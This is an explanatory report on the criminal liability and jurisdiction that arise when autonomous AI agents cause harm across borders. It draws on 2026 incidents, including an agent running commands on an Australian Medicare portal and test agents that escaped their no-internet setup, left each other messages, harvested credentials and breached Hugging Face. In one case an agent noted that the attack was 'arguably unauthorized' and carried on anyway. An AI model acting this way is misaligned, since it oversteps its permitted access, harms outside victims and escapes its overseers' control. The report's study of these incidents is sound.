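# Holding someone liable when an autonomous AI agent causes harm in another country

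## How an AI agent started in one country causes harm in another

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites, running code and sending messages. Its operator can start it in one country while it acts on computers in another. If it causes harm there, the laws of several countries may apply, and the people who might be liable live outside the jurisdiction of the victim's police. Courts have dealt with human hackers in other countries for decades, but an autonomous agent makes liability harder to settle because it may do harm that no person chose or instructed. In June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running an agent internally when the agent broke into an Australian government statistics website.

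### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, runs a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can download figures on benefits and spending. OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the safeguards that the company's public products usually have.

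Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the documents in parliament on 23 November. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal. (It was still 18 June in the United States, and some accounts use that date.) Nobody at OpenAI or in Canberra appears to have noticed. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of past agent runs. According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company began reviewing its training incidents after the discovery that its agents had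 hacked another firm, Hugging Face.

On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public from New York on 24 September, Australian time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that his colleagues had used that address because they saw the matter as technical and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties" (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

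OpenAI's email gives the fullest description of what the agent did. Without logging in, the agent could send commands through the portal's public report tool, and the server would run them. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as telling reporters that the agent had "accessed both public and non–public files" and that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage".

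The public accounts differed on whether the agent had altered anything. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated Albanese's claim as an allegation OpenAI had not corroborated. The email brings the two accounts much closer, since OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. Whether the agent wrote anything else is still unclear.

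There is also a dispute over whether this was a break-in at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. If so, the agent may have simply followed the site's directions, and the files it "wrote" may have been chart images that the portal generated on every request. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the same reporter it was unclear whether the episode was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". OpenAI's own email weakens the most innocent explanation, because making a server run one's instructions and leaving a test file there goes well beyond downloading a report. But the lack of a password could still matter in court, where a hacking charge usually depends on whether the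 access was unauthorised. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when the doubts surfaced.

Albanese said his government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He also ordered a review of how the law should respond.

Medicare was one of several Australian targets. Kwon apologised to the committee on 6 October because OpenAI's models had "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to", and the company had by then disclosed another incident at the New South Wales national parks service, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, traced real attack techniques used against the Australian Institute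 of Health and Welfare and two American sites to groups of agents that researchers had already linked to OpenAI. Martin reports the lab's finding that the agents were doing ordinary data retrieval unrelated to cybersecurity at the time.

### Hugging Face and the other disclosures

The Hugging Face breach happened a month later, though the public learned of it first. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' safeguards, and the agents were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, but the agents rarely gave up. They found ways to reach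 the internet, left messages for one another on an internal software server, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

On 10 July an agent collected Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the following days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July.

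Two details in OpenAI's account would interest a prosecutor. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and testing resumed. One agent also wrote in its recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

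Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfigured test for an AI model's intrusion into another company, and that Google made a comparable disclosure. Agents can also cause harm without hacking. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports.

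OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so American law can largely handle that breach on its own. The Medicare and wiki episodes crossed a border, and the company responsible was headquartered in the same place in all three cases.

### Who could be answerable

In this report, the developer is the person or organisation that built the AI model or agent, and the deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent running under its control. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, which makes them simpler than many cases will be.

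In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which an AI model's developer and deployer were different parties. In one, the deployer was Irregular, a security firm that was running OpenAI's models in a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

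The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was the deployer in the other incident. It ran models from OpenAI and another laboratory in a simulated network with live internet access, and identified 19 events in which they went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. The institute had named systems that were off limits but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. A victim of either incident could point to at least two organisations that had each controlled part of what went wrong.

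The agent itself cannot be the defendant, because criminal courts try only human beings and, in many countries, organisations such as companies that the law treats as persons. Software has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose, and it cannot answer a summons or enter a plea. A court could perhaps order a company to delete a model, but that would be a sanction against the company. Legislatures could in principle give software legal personality, as they did with companies, but any fine would then come out of whatever funds its owner had chosen to leave it.

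### Authority across a border, and three kinds of liability

When an Australian minister says that an American company may have broken Australian law, two separate powers matter. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to apply its law to an act or a person. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to arrest, search or seize, which stops at the state's border unless the other state consents. Australia may well be entitled to treat an intrusion into a Services Australia server as a crime even though the people who started the agent were in the United States, but its police cannot seize logs from an office in San Francisco without US consent. Much of the difficulty in cross-border cases arises because a state's law can apply to people whom the state has no power to arrest or search.

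The kind of liability matters as much as the place. In a criminal case, the state must usually prove a guilty state of mind as well as the act, and must meet the highest standard of proof, which in common-law countries is beyond reasonable doubt. Conviction can mean prison for a person and a fine for a company. In a civil case, the victim sues for compensation or for an order to stop, needs only to show that its version is more likely than not, and can often win by proving carelessness. In a regulatory case, a public authority acts against a firm that falls under its rules. The authority can demand documents, order changes and impose penalties, often without showing that anyone meant harm. Lawsuits and an EU inquiry followed the 2026 incidents, so the civil and regulatory routes are already in use.

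### What a prosecution has to get through

A criminal case over an agent's act abroad has to clear five steps, and failure at any one of them ends it.

Prosecutors first need an offence that covers the conduct and a rule that extends that offence to acts started in another country. In the Medicare portal example, people dispute whether the open entry point meant the access was authorised. If it was, there may be no hacking offence to charge.

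Next they must prove fault against a person or a company. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, refers repeatedly to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's apparent intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department did have statutes for a company that tested its agents recklessly. Their disagreement is narrow, because Raj was speaking of companies that never meant to hack anyone, while Zweiback had in mind a company that ignored a danger. OpenAI's late-May warning signs would matter far more in the kind of case Zweiback described.

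Evidence has to show what the agent did, who started it, and what they knew. The operator holds most of this evidence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held the agent's records in another country and voluntarily offered Services Australia "supporting evidence". If an operator doesn't offer evidence, investigators have to use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another state's criminal case.

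Custody means getting the accused before the court. A person abroad must come voluntarily, be arrested while travelling, or be extradited, which means one state formally surrenders them to another for trial or punishment. Prosecutors cannot extradite a company, so they have to serve it with charges and rely on it having property, staff or a reputation to protect in their country.

A conviction then depends on evidence that the defence will contest and that may include types of logs few judges or jurors have seen before.

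The chance of a conviction is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For illustration, if each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance of a conviction is about 33%. If the chance of getting custody of the suspect drops to 2%, as might happen when their government shelters them, and the other four chances stay at 80%, the chance of a conviction falls below 1%. No improvement in the hacking statute would then raise it much. Which step is weakest depends mostly on who the operator is and where they are.

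### Four situations

The case that has dominated 2026 involves a known company in a cooperating state. OpenAI admitted its part in both breaches, has a known address, and sent an executive to Sydney to apologise. Identity and custody are therefore minor problems, and evidence can at least be obtained, but fault is hard to establish. By late September the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the companies, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models intending to commit a crime, as Tucker reports.

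A freelance programmer in Canada might leave an agent running overnight on a home computer, and the agent might break into a clinic's records in France. Because the two countries cooperate in criminal cases, the French authorities could ask Canada for evidence and for the programmer's extradition. Fault may be easier to establish than in a large company, where knowledge is spread across teams, because one person chose the task and the settings. But the programmer has no security department to review past runs, so may never learn what the agent did, and has little reason to report it.

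If the agent's operator is in a state that will not extradite them, the case stalls because prosecutors cannot get custody, even if the law clearly applies and the evidence is good. Many states refuse to surrender their own nationals, some have no extradition treaty with the victim's country, and a few tolerate hackers who attack their rivals. Prosecutors can still bring charges and wait for the accused to travel.

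In the last kind of case, nobody can identify the operator. Bot Mutiny, summarising a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes an attack on South Korean banks using Claude agents and an AI hacking tool, and identifies the attacker only as Chinese-speaking. A human directed that attack, so fault would be clear if the attacker were identified. An agent that strays without orders could leave just as little trace of its operator, who might not know it had done anything wrong.

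A case can move from one of these situations to another. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, it described the intruder as an AI agent system but had not heard from the company running it. Services Australia did not know it had an intruder until it opened the email. In both cases, the operator was identified because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward, which had little to do with the law a prosecutor would use against it.

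## When a country's criminal law applies to acts committed abroad

To charge OpenAI over the Medicare portal, prosecutors in Canberra would have to show that Australian criminal law applies to something an American company started in the United States. The usual answer is that a crime can happen in more than one place at once. Lawyers often trace this idea to the 1927 Lotus case, which concerned a collision between two steamships.

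### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him of causing the deaths by negligence. France objected that only its courts could try a French officer for acts aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, where the judges split six to six in 1927 and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

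The *Lotus* judgment is the usual authority for the distinction between jurisdiction to enforce and jurisdiction to prescribe. *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, a digest, quotes the judgment's rule that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another" unless some rule permits it. But a state may try a case in its own courts about acts abroad unless some rule forbids it. Turkey had arrested Demons in its own port, so it had only applied its law to events elsewhere.

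The judges also found a territorial link. They treated a ship as if it were part of its flag state's territory, which put the negligence in France and the deaths in Turkey. Without the deaths there would have been no offence, so they held that the act and its effect were legally inseparable. They noted that courts in many countries already treated a crime as committed in their own territory if one of its elements, especially its effects, occurred there. Lawyers now call jurisdiction based on where the act began subjective territoriality, and jurisdiction based on where it took effect objective territoriality.

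Serdy (2026), writing for the judgment's centenary, says it meets near-universal disapproval. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, where only the flag state or the accused's own state may now prosecute. Many critics also reject the sweeping proposition that states may do whatever no rule forbids. The judgment's territorial reasoning has lasted much better, and most modern hacking laws depend on it.

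### Effects without a territorial element

Objective territoriality requires some element of the offence to occur in the prosecuting state. The broader effects doctrine bases jurisdiction on the consequences that conduct abroad has in that state. American courts developed it in competition cases from the 1940s, since members of a cartel can meet and fix prices entirely in one country while buyers in another pay more.

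The United States later extended the doctrine to criminal charges. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (Selya, 1997), a federal appeals court considered whether a Japanese paper company could be prosecuted for fixing prices at meetings held entirely in Japan, a question it called "hitherto unanswered". Japan's government filed a brief in the case. The trial court had dismissed the charge, but the appeals court reinstated it because prosecutors alleged that the price-fixing was intended to have, and did have, substantial effects in the United States. The trial court later acquitted the company.

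Governments have often resented other states' claims of jurisdiction based on the effects of acts committed abroad. Gerber argues in *Beyond Balancing* that such jurisdiction is incompatible with the premises of the traditional territorial view. If any effect is enough, a state whose economy is connected to everyone else's can regulate almost anyone.

Courts and scholars have therefore tried to define which effects count. In the United States they often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under § 409 of the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, published in 2018, international law recognises a state's authority over conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory" (quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open casebook). Section 408 separately covers persons,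 property and conduct inside the territory. The previous edition, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, referred to a "substantial, direct, and foreseeable effect". American and European Union competition law use similar formulas. In its 2017 *Intel* ruling, the EU's highest court accepted that probable effects are enough to meet the foreseeability requirement.

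Under the Restatement (Third), a state's exercise of jurisdiction had to be reasonable even where the state had a good territorial link. Section 403 required states to weigh factors such as the activity's link to their territory and the responsible person's connections to them. The American Society of International Law, describing that edition, likewise says that effects jurisdiction requires a substantial effect and must be exercised reasonably. The Restatement (Fourth) requires only a "genuine connection" as a matter of international law, because its drafters found too little state practice to support case-by-case balancing. In the new edition, reasonableness is mainly a principle that American courts use to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sees this as a wider shift in the new edition from limits based on customary international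 law to limits based on American law.

OpenAI could hardly deny that Australia has a genuine connection with an intrusion into an Australian government server. It is more doubtful that the effect was "substantial". Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor", but also unacceptable. Australian prosecutors do not need the effects doctrine, however, because access to the server is itself part of the crime.

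### Australia's Criminal Code

The federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. Section 476.3, a single sentence in the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), applies section 15.1 to all of them. Section 15.1 contains a list of links to Australia, at least one of which must exist for there to be an offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A* reproduces the list, which comes to this:

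- The conduct occurs wholly or partly in Australia, or on an Australian ship or aircraft.
- The conduct occurs wholly abroad, but a result of it occurs at least partly in one of those places.
- The conduct occurs wholly abroad, and the accused is an Australian citizen or a company incorporated in Australia.
- The charge is for an ancillary offence such as attempt or conspiracy, committed abroad, and the main offence or its result occurs in Australia or was meant to.

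A "result" here must be an element of the offence. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the law slightly too broadly, as covering crimes that result in harm within Australia. Suppose an agent broke into a server in Ireland and copied the records of Australian patients. The patients would suffer in Australia, but the access would have occurred in Ireland, so the second link would probably not be met.

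On an ordinary reading, the section covers the Medicare portal if its server was in Australia, because the access then happened there and the second link exists. The Code also defines causation broadly, so that a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". A company that built the agent, set its task and connected it to the internet would find it hard to argue that its contribution was minor, even though no employee chose the portal.

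A criminal law that applies abroad is of little use if the conduct does not fit an offence. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, named unauthorised access to restricted data as the relevant example. That offence, in section 478.1, carries up to two years in prison. "Restricted data" means data behind an access control system, so the dispute over whether the portal's entry point was open would matter. Section 477.2, on unauthorised modification, does not require the data to be restricted, and adding data counts as modifying it. That section could cover the test file, although prosecutors would also have to prove what someone at the company knew and what risk they took.

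#### The defence based on foreign law

Section 15.1 also gives an accused a defence if the conduct occurred wholly in a foreign country, that country has no corresponding offence, and the accused is neither an Australian citizen nor an Australian company. The accused must point to some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The Attorney-General's Department notes that the defence is unavailable when Australia's jurisdiction rests on the accused's nationality. An Australian start-up therefore could not rely on the lax laws of the country where it ran its agent.

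The defence would not help OpenAI, because both federal and Californian law punish hacking. The defence depends on whether a corresponding offence exists, so it would probably not be enough for OpenAI's lawyers to show that an American court would be likely to acquit on these facts. They might support that argument with a 2022 case about LinkedIn, in which a federal appeals court doubted that collecting data from web pages open to everyone counts as access "without authorization".

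Another provision may remove the defence altogether, because the defence covers only conduct wholly abroad. Under section 16.2, a person who sends, or "causes to be sent", an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia has acted partly in Australia (Attorney-General's Department, *16.2 When conduct taken to occur partly in Australia*). If OpenAI caused its agent's commands to be sent to the portal, it acted partly in Australia, and prosecutors could rely on the first link in section 15.1 as well as the second. They would also not need the attorney-general's written consent, which the Code requires before proceedings against a foreigner for conduct wholly in a foreign country.

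The ILOVEYOU worm shows how much depends on the word "causes". In May 2000 it spread from Manila to millions of computers by emailing itself to each victim's contacts. The Philippines had no law against hacking at the time, and prosecutors dropped the case against Onel de Guzman, the student they suspected. If the same thing happened under the current Australian Code, the worm's author would want to use the foreign-law defence, and prosecutors would answer that he had caused the emails to be sent to Australia, although he had chosen almost none of the recipients. The prosecutors' argument seems sound for a program written to spread. It is weaker for an agent asked to look up statistics, because its operator expected ordinary requests for web pages. Even so, section 16.2 does not require the communication to be the one the sender wanted.

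### Britain's "significant link"

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies wherever the act occurred and wherever the accused was, provided there is at least one "significant link" with the "home country concerned" (England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland). For the basic offence of unauthorised access, a link exists if the accused was in the home country when doing the act that made the computer perform a function, or if the computer holding the targeted program or data was there. Since 2015 the law has also covered British nationals abroad, but only if the act was also a crime in the country where it took place.

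In the same year, Parliament added an offence with a wider link for the most serious attacks. It covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or create a significant risk of it. A prosecution can go ahead if the damage or risk arose in the home country, even if neither the accused nor the computer was there. This is close to the effects doctrine, but limited to grave harm.

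If the Medicare portal had belonged to a hospital in Leeds, the server's location would have been enough to give an English court jurisdiction. The same Act would also apply if a company's staff in Manchester started an agent that broke into a server in Sydney, because the staff's presence in England would supply the link.

### The American statute and *Ivanov*

The reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends on which computer is involved. Most of its offences concern a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that this covers at least every computer connected to the internet. In October 2001, Congress amended the definition to include computers outside the United States whose use affects American interstate or foreign commerce or communication.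 The Justice Department said at the time that the change would help it investigate hackers who merely passed through American networks, and would allow it to prosecute them.

A federal judge in Connecticut ruled on the opposite situation two months later, under the older wording. Prosecutors alleged that Aleksey Ivanov, working from Chelyabinsk, Russia, had broken into the computers of Online Information Bureau, a company in Vernon, Connecticut, that processed data for online merchants. They said he had obtained the master passwords and then asked for about $10,000 to secure the system. They charged him with conspiracy, computer fraud, extortion and possessing stolen access credentials. Ivanov, by then in American custody, asked the court to dismiss the case because he had been in Russia when the alleged crimes took place.

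In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), the judge refused to dismiss the charges, for two reasons. First, the charges were territorial because Ivanov had intended harmful effects in the United States and had produced them there. The data and passwords were on machines in Vernon, Connecticut, so the access occurred there, however complicated the remote process. Second, the judge found that Congress had meant each of the statutes to apply to conduct abroad. For the CFAA, he pointed to the statute's reference to foreign commerce.

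*Ivanov* is a trial court decision that binds no other court, but its reasoning about where the crime took place applies easily to AI agents. If an operator in Russia had started an agent that broke into the Vernon machines, the access would still have happened in Vernon. The judge's reasoning about intention applies less well. Ivanov started and controlled the process and knew whom he was robbing, whereas a deployer may start an agent and learn its target months later.

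In the Medicare case, American prosecutors would be applying US law to conduct involving a portal abroad. Section 408 of the Restatement covers whatever OpenAI's staff did in the United States. For the portal, prosecutors would use the 2001 addition and argue that the use of a public website open to American researchers affects foreign communication with the United States. That is probably enough, though OpenAI could contest it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert on the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, asks whether a company can face CFAA liability when the "actor" is an autonomous agent, which is a question about fault.

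The table compares how the three countries' hacking laws would treat four kinds of link, assuming the rest of the offence is proved.

| Only link to the country | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer acts there | Yes | Yes | Yes, if use of the target affects US commerce or communication |
| The target computer is there | Yes, subject to the foreign-law defence | Yes | Yes |
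| Rented servers running the agent are there | Probably | Probably not | Possibly, on the same condition as above |
| The deployer is a national | Yes, including companies | Individuals only, if the act is also a crime where it took place | No separate rule |

### Why the deployer's home state has the easiest reach

A victim's state has to argue that its criminal law covers something a foreigner did elsewhere. The deployer's home state can usually show that a person started the agent inside its borders, and other governments are unlikely to object if it prosecutes. It can also arrest that person or search their office without asking another government.

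Courts in common-law countries once hesitated to punish crimes whose victims were all abroad, but that reluctance has mostly gone. The Canadian textbook chapter *Transnational Crimes of Domestic Concern* uses the term "qualified territoriality" for offences that span several states but have sufficient links to the prosecuting state. The leading Canadian case, *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), concerned a Toronto telephone room that sold worthless mining shares to Americans, who sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a "real and substantial link" with Canada was enough for Canada to prosecute. Under that test, Canada could try the freelance programmer whose overnight agent broke into a French clinic, even if France had not requested his extradition.

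A government may have the power to prosecute acts committed abroad and choose not to use it. Australia's Criminal Code exempts staff of three intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, from liability for computer acts that they reasonably believe will take effect abroad, as long as they are properly doing the agency's work. If one of those agencies lost control of an agent overseas, Australia might have no offence to charge, even though it could claim jurisdiction most easily. The American government has not exempted AI companies in this way, but the FBI director's remarks in September suggested that it was reluctant to charge a company that meant no harm.

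### When the agent picks the target

In nearly all the older cases, the defendant had the foreign victim in mind. Ivanov knew he was dealing with an American company, and the paper manufacturers were selling to North America. An AI agent may reach a server in Portugal because a search result led it there, and its deployer may never have thought about Portugal.

In his dissent in the *Lotus* case, the Dutch judge Bernard Loder accepted that a state may punish someone who shoots across its frontier or posts a bomb to an address there, because that person means to do harm in that place. But Demons, the officer on watch, had not chosen his victims or meant to hurt anyone, and Loder thought it a fiction to treat his offence as committed on the Turkish ship. The majority applied the territorial principle to negligence anyway. An officer on watch can foresee hitting another ship, though he can hardly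 foresee which country's flag it will fly.

Modern hacking statutes have followed the majority. Section 15.1 of the Australian Code does not require, for jurisdiction, that the accused foresaw a result in Australia. The British test depends on where the computer was, and the American definition depends on how people use the computer. A deployer who released an agent onto the open internet could therefore face charges in a country the deployer had never considered, provided the deployer had the state of mind that the offence requires.

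Foreseeability matters more where a state has to rely on effects alone, as with the Australian patients whose records were in Ireland. It could also matter when the United States charges a foreign deployer. Some American appeals courts require a sufficient connection between the accused and the United States, so that the prosecution is not arbitrary or unfair. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), a court in New York found that connection where foreigners acting abroad aimed to harm Americans or American interests. A programmer in Brazil whose agent unexpectedly got into a server in Ohio had no such aim. Prosecutors would say that the break-in occurred in Ohio, so the case is an ordinary territorial one, as in *Ivanov*, and they would probably win. But the programmer's lack of such an aim would give the defence a credible argument that was not available to a hacker like Ivanov.

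A court that required foreseeability would have to decide whether the deployer must have been able to foresee harm in the country where it occurred, harm in some foreign country, or merely contact with foreign computers. Any company that gives an agent open internet access can foresee contact with foreign computers, so that test would exclude almost nobody. Requiring foreseeable harm in the particular country would reward deployers for ignoring where their agents went. Requiring foreseeable harm in some foreign country seems the most sensible, because the deployer is equally careless whichever country the agent reaches.

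The Medicare incident is an easier case than this. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, the agent had to find Australia's own spending figures. Visiting Australian government websites was the natural way to do that. OpenAI could say that it never foresaw a break-in, but it could not plausibly deny expecting its agent to reach Australia. The Hugging Face tests had no such connection with any place, because the agents were solving exercises meant to stay inside the company's own systems. If their search for answers had led them to a server in Kenya, the intrusion would have been the only link with Kenya.

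### When the agent runs on servers in a third country

Companies rent computing power wherever it is cheap or available, so staff in California may start an agent that runs in a data centre in Finland and breaks into a computer in Australia. It is not obvious whether the deployer acted in California, Finland, or both.

The location of the servers hardly matters to the victim's state. Australian law would apply because the access happened in Australia, whichever foreign country the commands came from. The location could matter to the foreign-law defence, since a deployer might choose a data centre in a country with no hacking offence and claim that its conduct occurred there. The better view is that the conduct occurred in California, where the staff wrote the instructions and started the agent, because criminal law is concerned with the acts of a person. Courts would probably reject the deployer's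 claim, since accepting it would let deployers choose their criminal law by choosing a cloud region.

Statutes differ on whether the third country, where the servers are, has a claim of its own. Australia's law would probably give it one, because section 16.2 also covers communications sent from a point in Australia to a point abroad. The British Act would not cover a Californian firm that rented servers in London and attacked a target in Sydney, because neither the accused nor the targeted computer would be in Britain, and the firm's use of the rented machines would be authorised. If the agent broke into a second British machine and used it as a stepping stone, that intrusion would be an offence with its own link to Britain. If a few of the servers that agents broke into at Hugging Face had been in other countries, each of those countries would have had a territorial claim to part of the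 episode.

If an agent copied itself to new machines, or started other agents on them, it would be even harder to say where the deployer's conduct took place. The deployer acted once, in one place, and the software did everything afterwards. Most legal systems would probably treat the later steps as results of that one act, as they do with a posted bomb. The conduct would then be located where the deployer acted, and the consequences in the states where they occur.

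### Which country goes first

Australia and the United States could both rightly claim jurisdiction over the Medicare case. The server is in Australia, while the company is in the United States, where people started the agent. New South Wales might have a separate claim over the incident at its national parks service because, as Chambers and Partners point out, hacking is an offence under state as well as federal law. If the agent ran on servers in another country, that country could also claim jurisdiction.

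International law has no general rule for ranking states' competing claims to jurisdiction. The *Lotus* judges found that jurisdiction in their case was concurrent, but did not say which state's claim should prevail. The Restatement (Third) suggested that when two states' rules conflict, a state should defer to the other if the other's interest is clearly greater, but each state would be judging its own interest. Under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, states that claim jurisdiction over the same offence are to consult "where appropriate" about the best place for a prosecution. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, went further in its 2003 guidelines, which presume that a case should go to the country where most of the criminality or most of the loss occurred, subject to factors such as the accused's whereabouts and the available evidence.

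Under the Eurojust presumption, Australia could base its case for prosecuting on the loss, and the United States could base its case on most of the conduct, though there was little of it. Nearly all the practical factors favour the United States, where the staff and records are. In most cross-border cases, the country that holds the accused prosecutes first, and other governments wait or ask for extradition.

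A prosecution in one country does not usually prevent another country from prosecuting the same conduct. Within the European Union and a few associated countries, a final judgment in one state generally bars a second trial in another for the same acts. Outside such arrangements, protection against a second trial is inconsistent. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that separate governments may each punish the same conduct under their own laws, partly because foreign prosecutions had never prevented American ones. A case in Sydney would therefore not stop the Justice Department from bringing its own, and a US decision not to prosecute OpenAI would not bind Australia.

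The greater risk in cases like these may be that neither country prosecutes, even though both have the legal power to. Each government can find a reason to leave the case to the other, since the accused is outside the victim's state and the victim does not vote in the accused's home state.

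## Proving fault when no person chose the act

If Australia or the United States charged OpenAI over the Medicare portal, prosecutors would have to prove the fault element of the offence, which is the state of mind the crime requires. This may be intention, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm). Hacking laws rely heavily on intention and knowledge. Their drafters assumed that a person would decide to break in, but no one has shown that anyone at OpenAI made that decision.

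### When someone tells an agent to break in

The drafters' assumption still holds when a user deliberately sends an agent to hack. A user who tells an agent to get into a company's payroll server intends the access and knows the company has not allowed it. It makes no difference that software found the flaw and typed the commands. US federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

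The attack on South Korean banks was a crime of this sort. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, gave a similar example to a US Senate hearing on 30 September. In his example, an AI model led attackers into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Tucker reports that the White House has already ordered prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers.

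Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so a user who tells an agent to break into "any hospital" has the intent that the offence requires. Intent is harder to prove when the instruction is vague. "Get me the figures, whatever it takes" might mean that the agent should work hard or that it should steal, and a jury would want to know what the user had seen the agent do before.

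### The American hacking offences

The main offences in the CFAA differ mostly in what the accused must have thought about the harm.

| CFAA offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None required | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain or to further another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
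| Entering a non-public federal government computer | Intentional access without authorisation | None required | 1 year |
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intention to cause damage | 10 years if losses reach $5,000 or another listed harm follows |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness about damage | 5 years, on the same condition |
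| Other damage | Intentional access without authorisation | None required, but damage and loss must follow | 1 year |

The Act's other offences cover matters such as fraud, extortion and national security secrets. They have further requirements, such as an intent to defraud, that do not fit what the AI companies have described.

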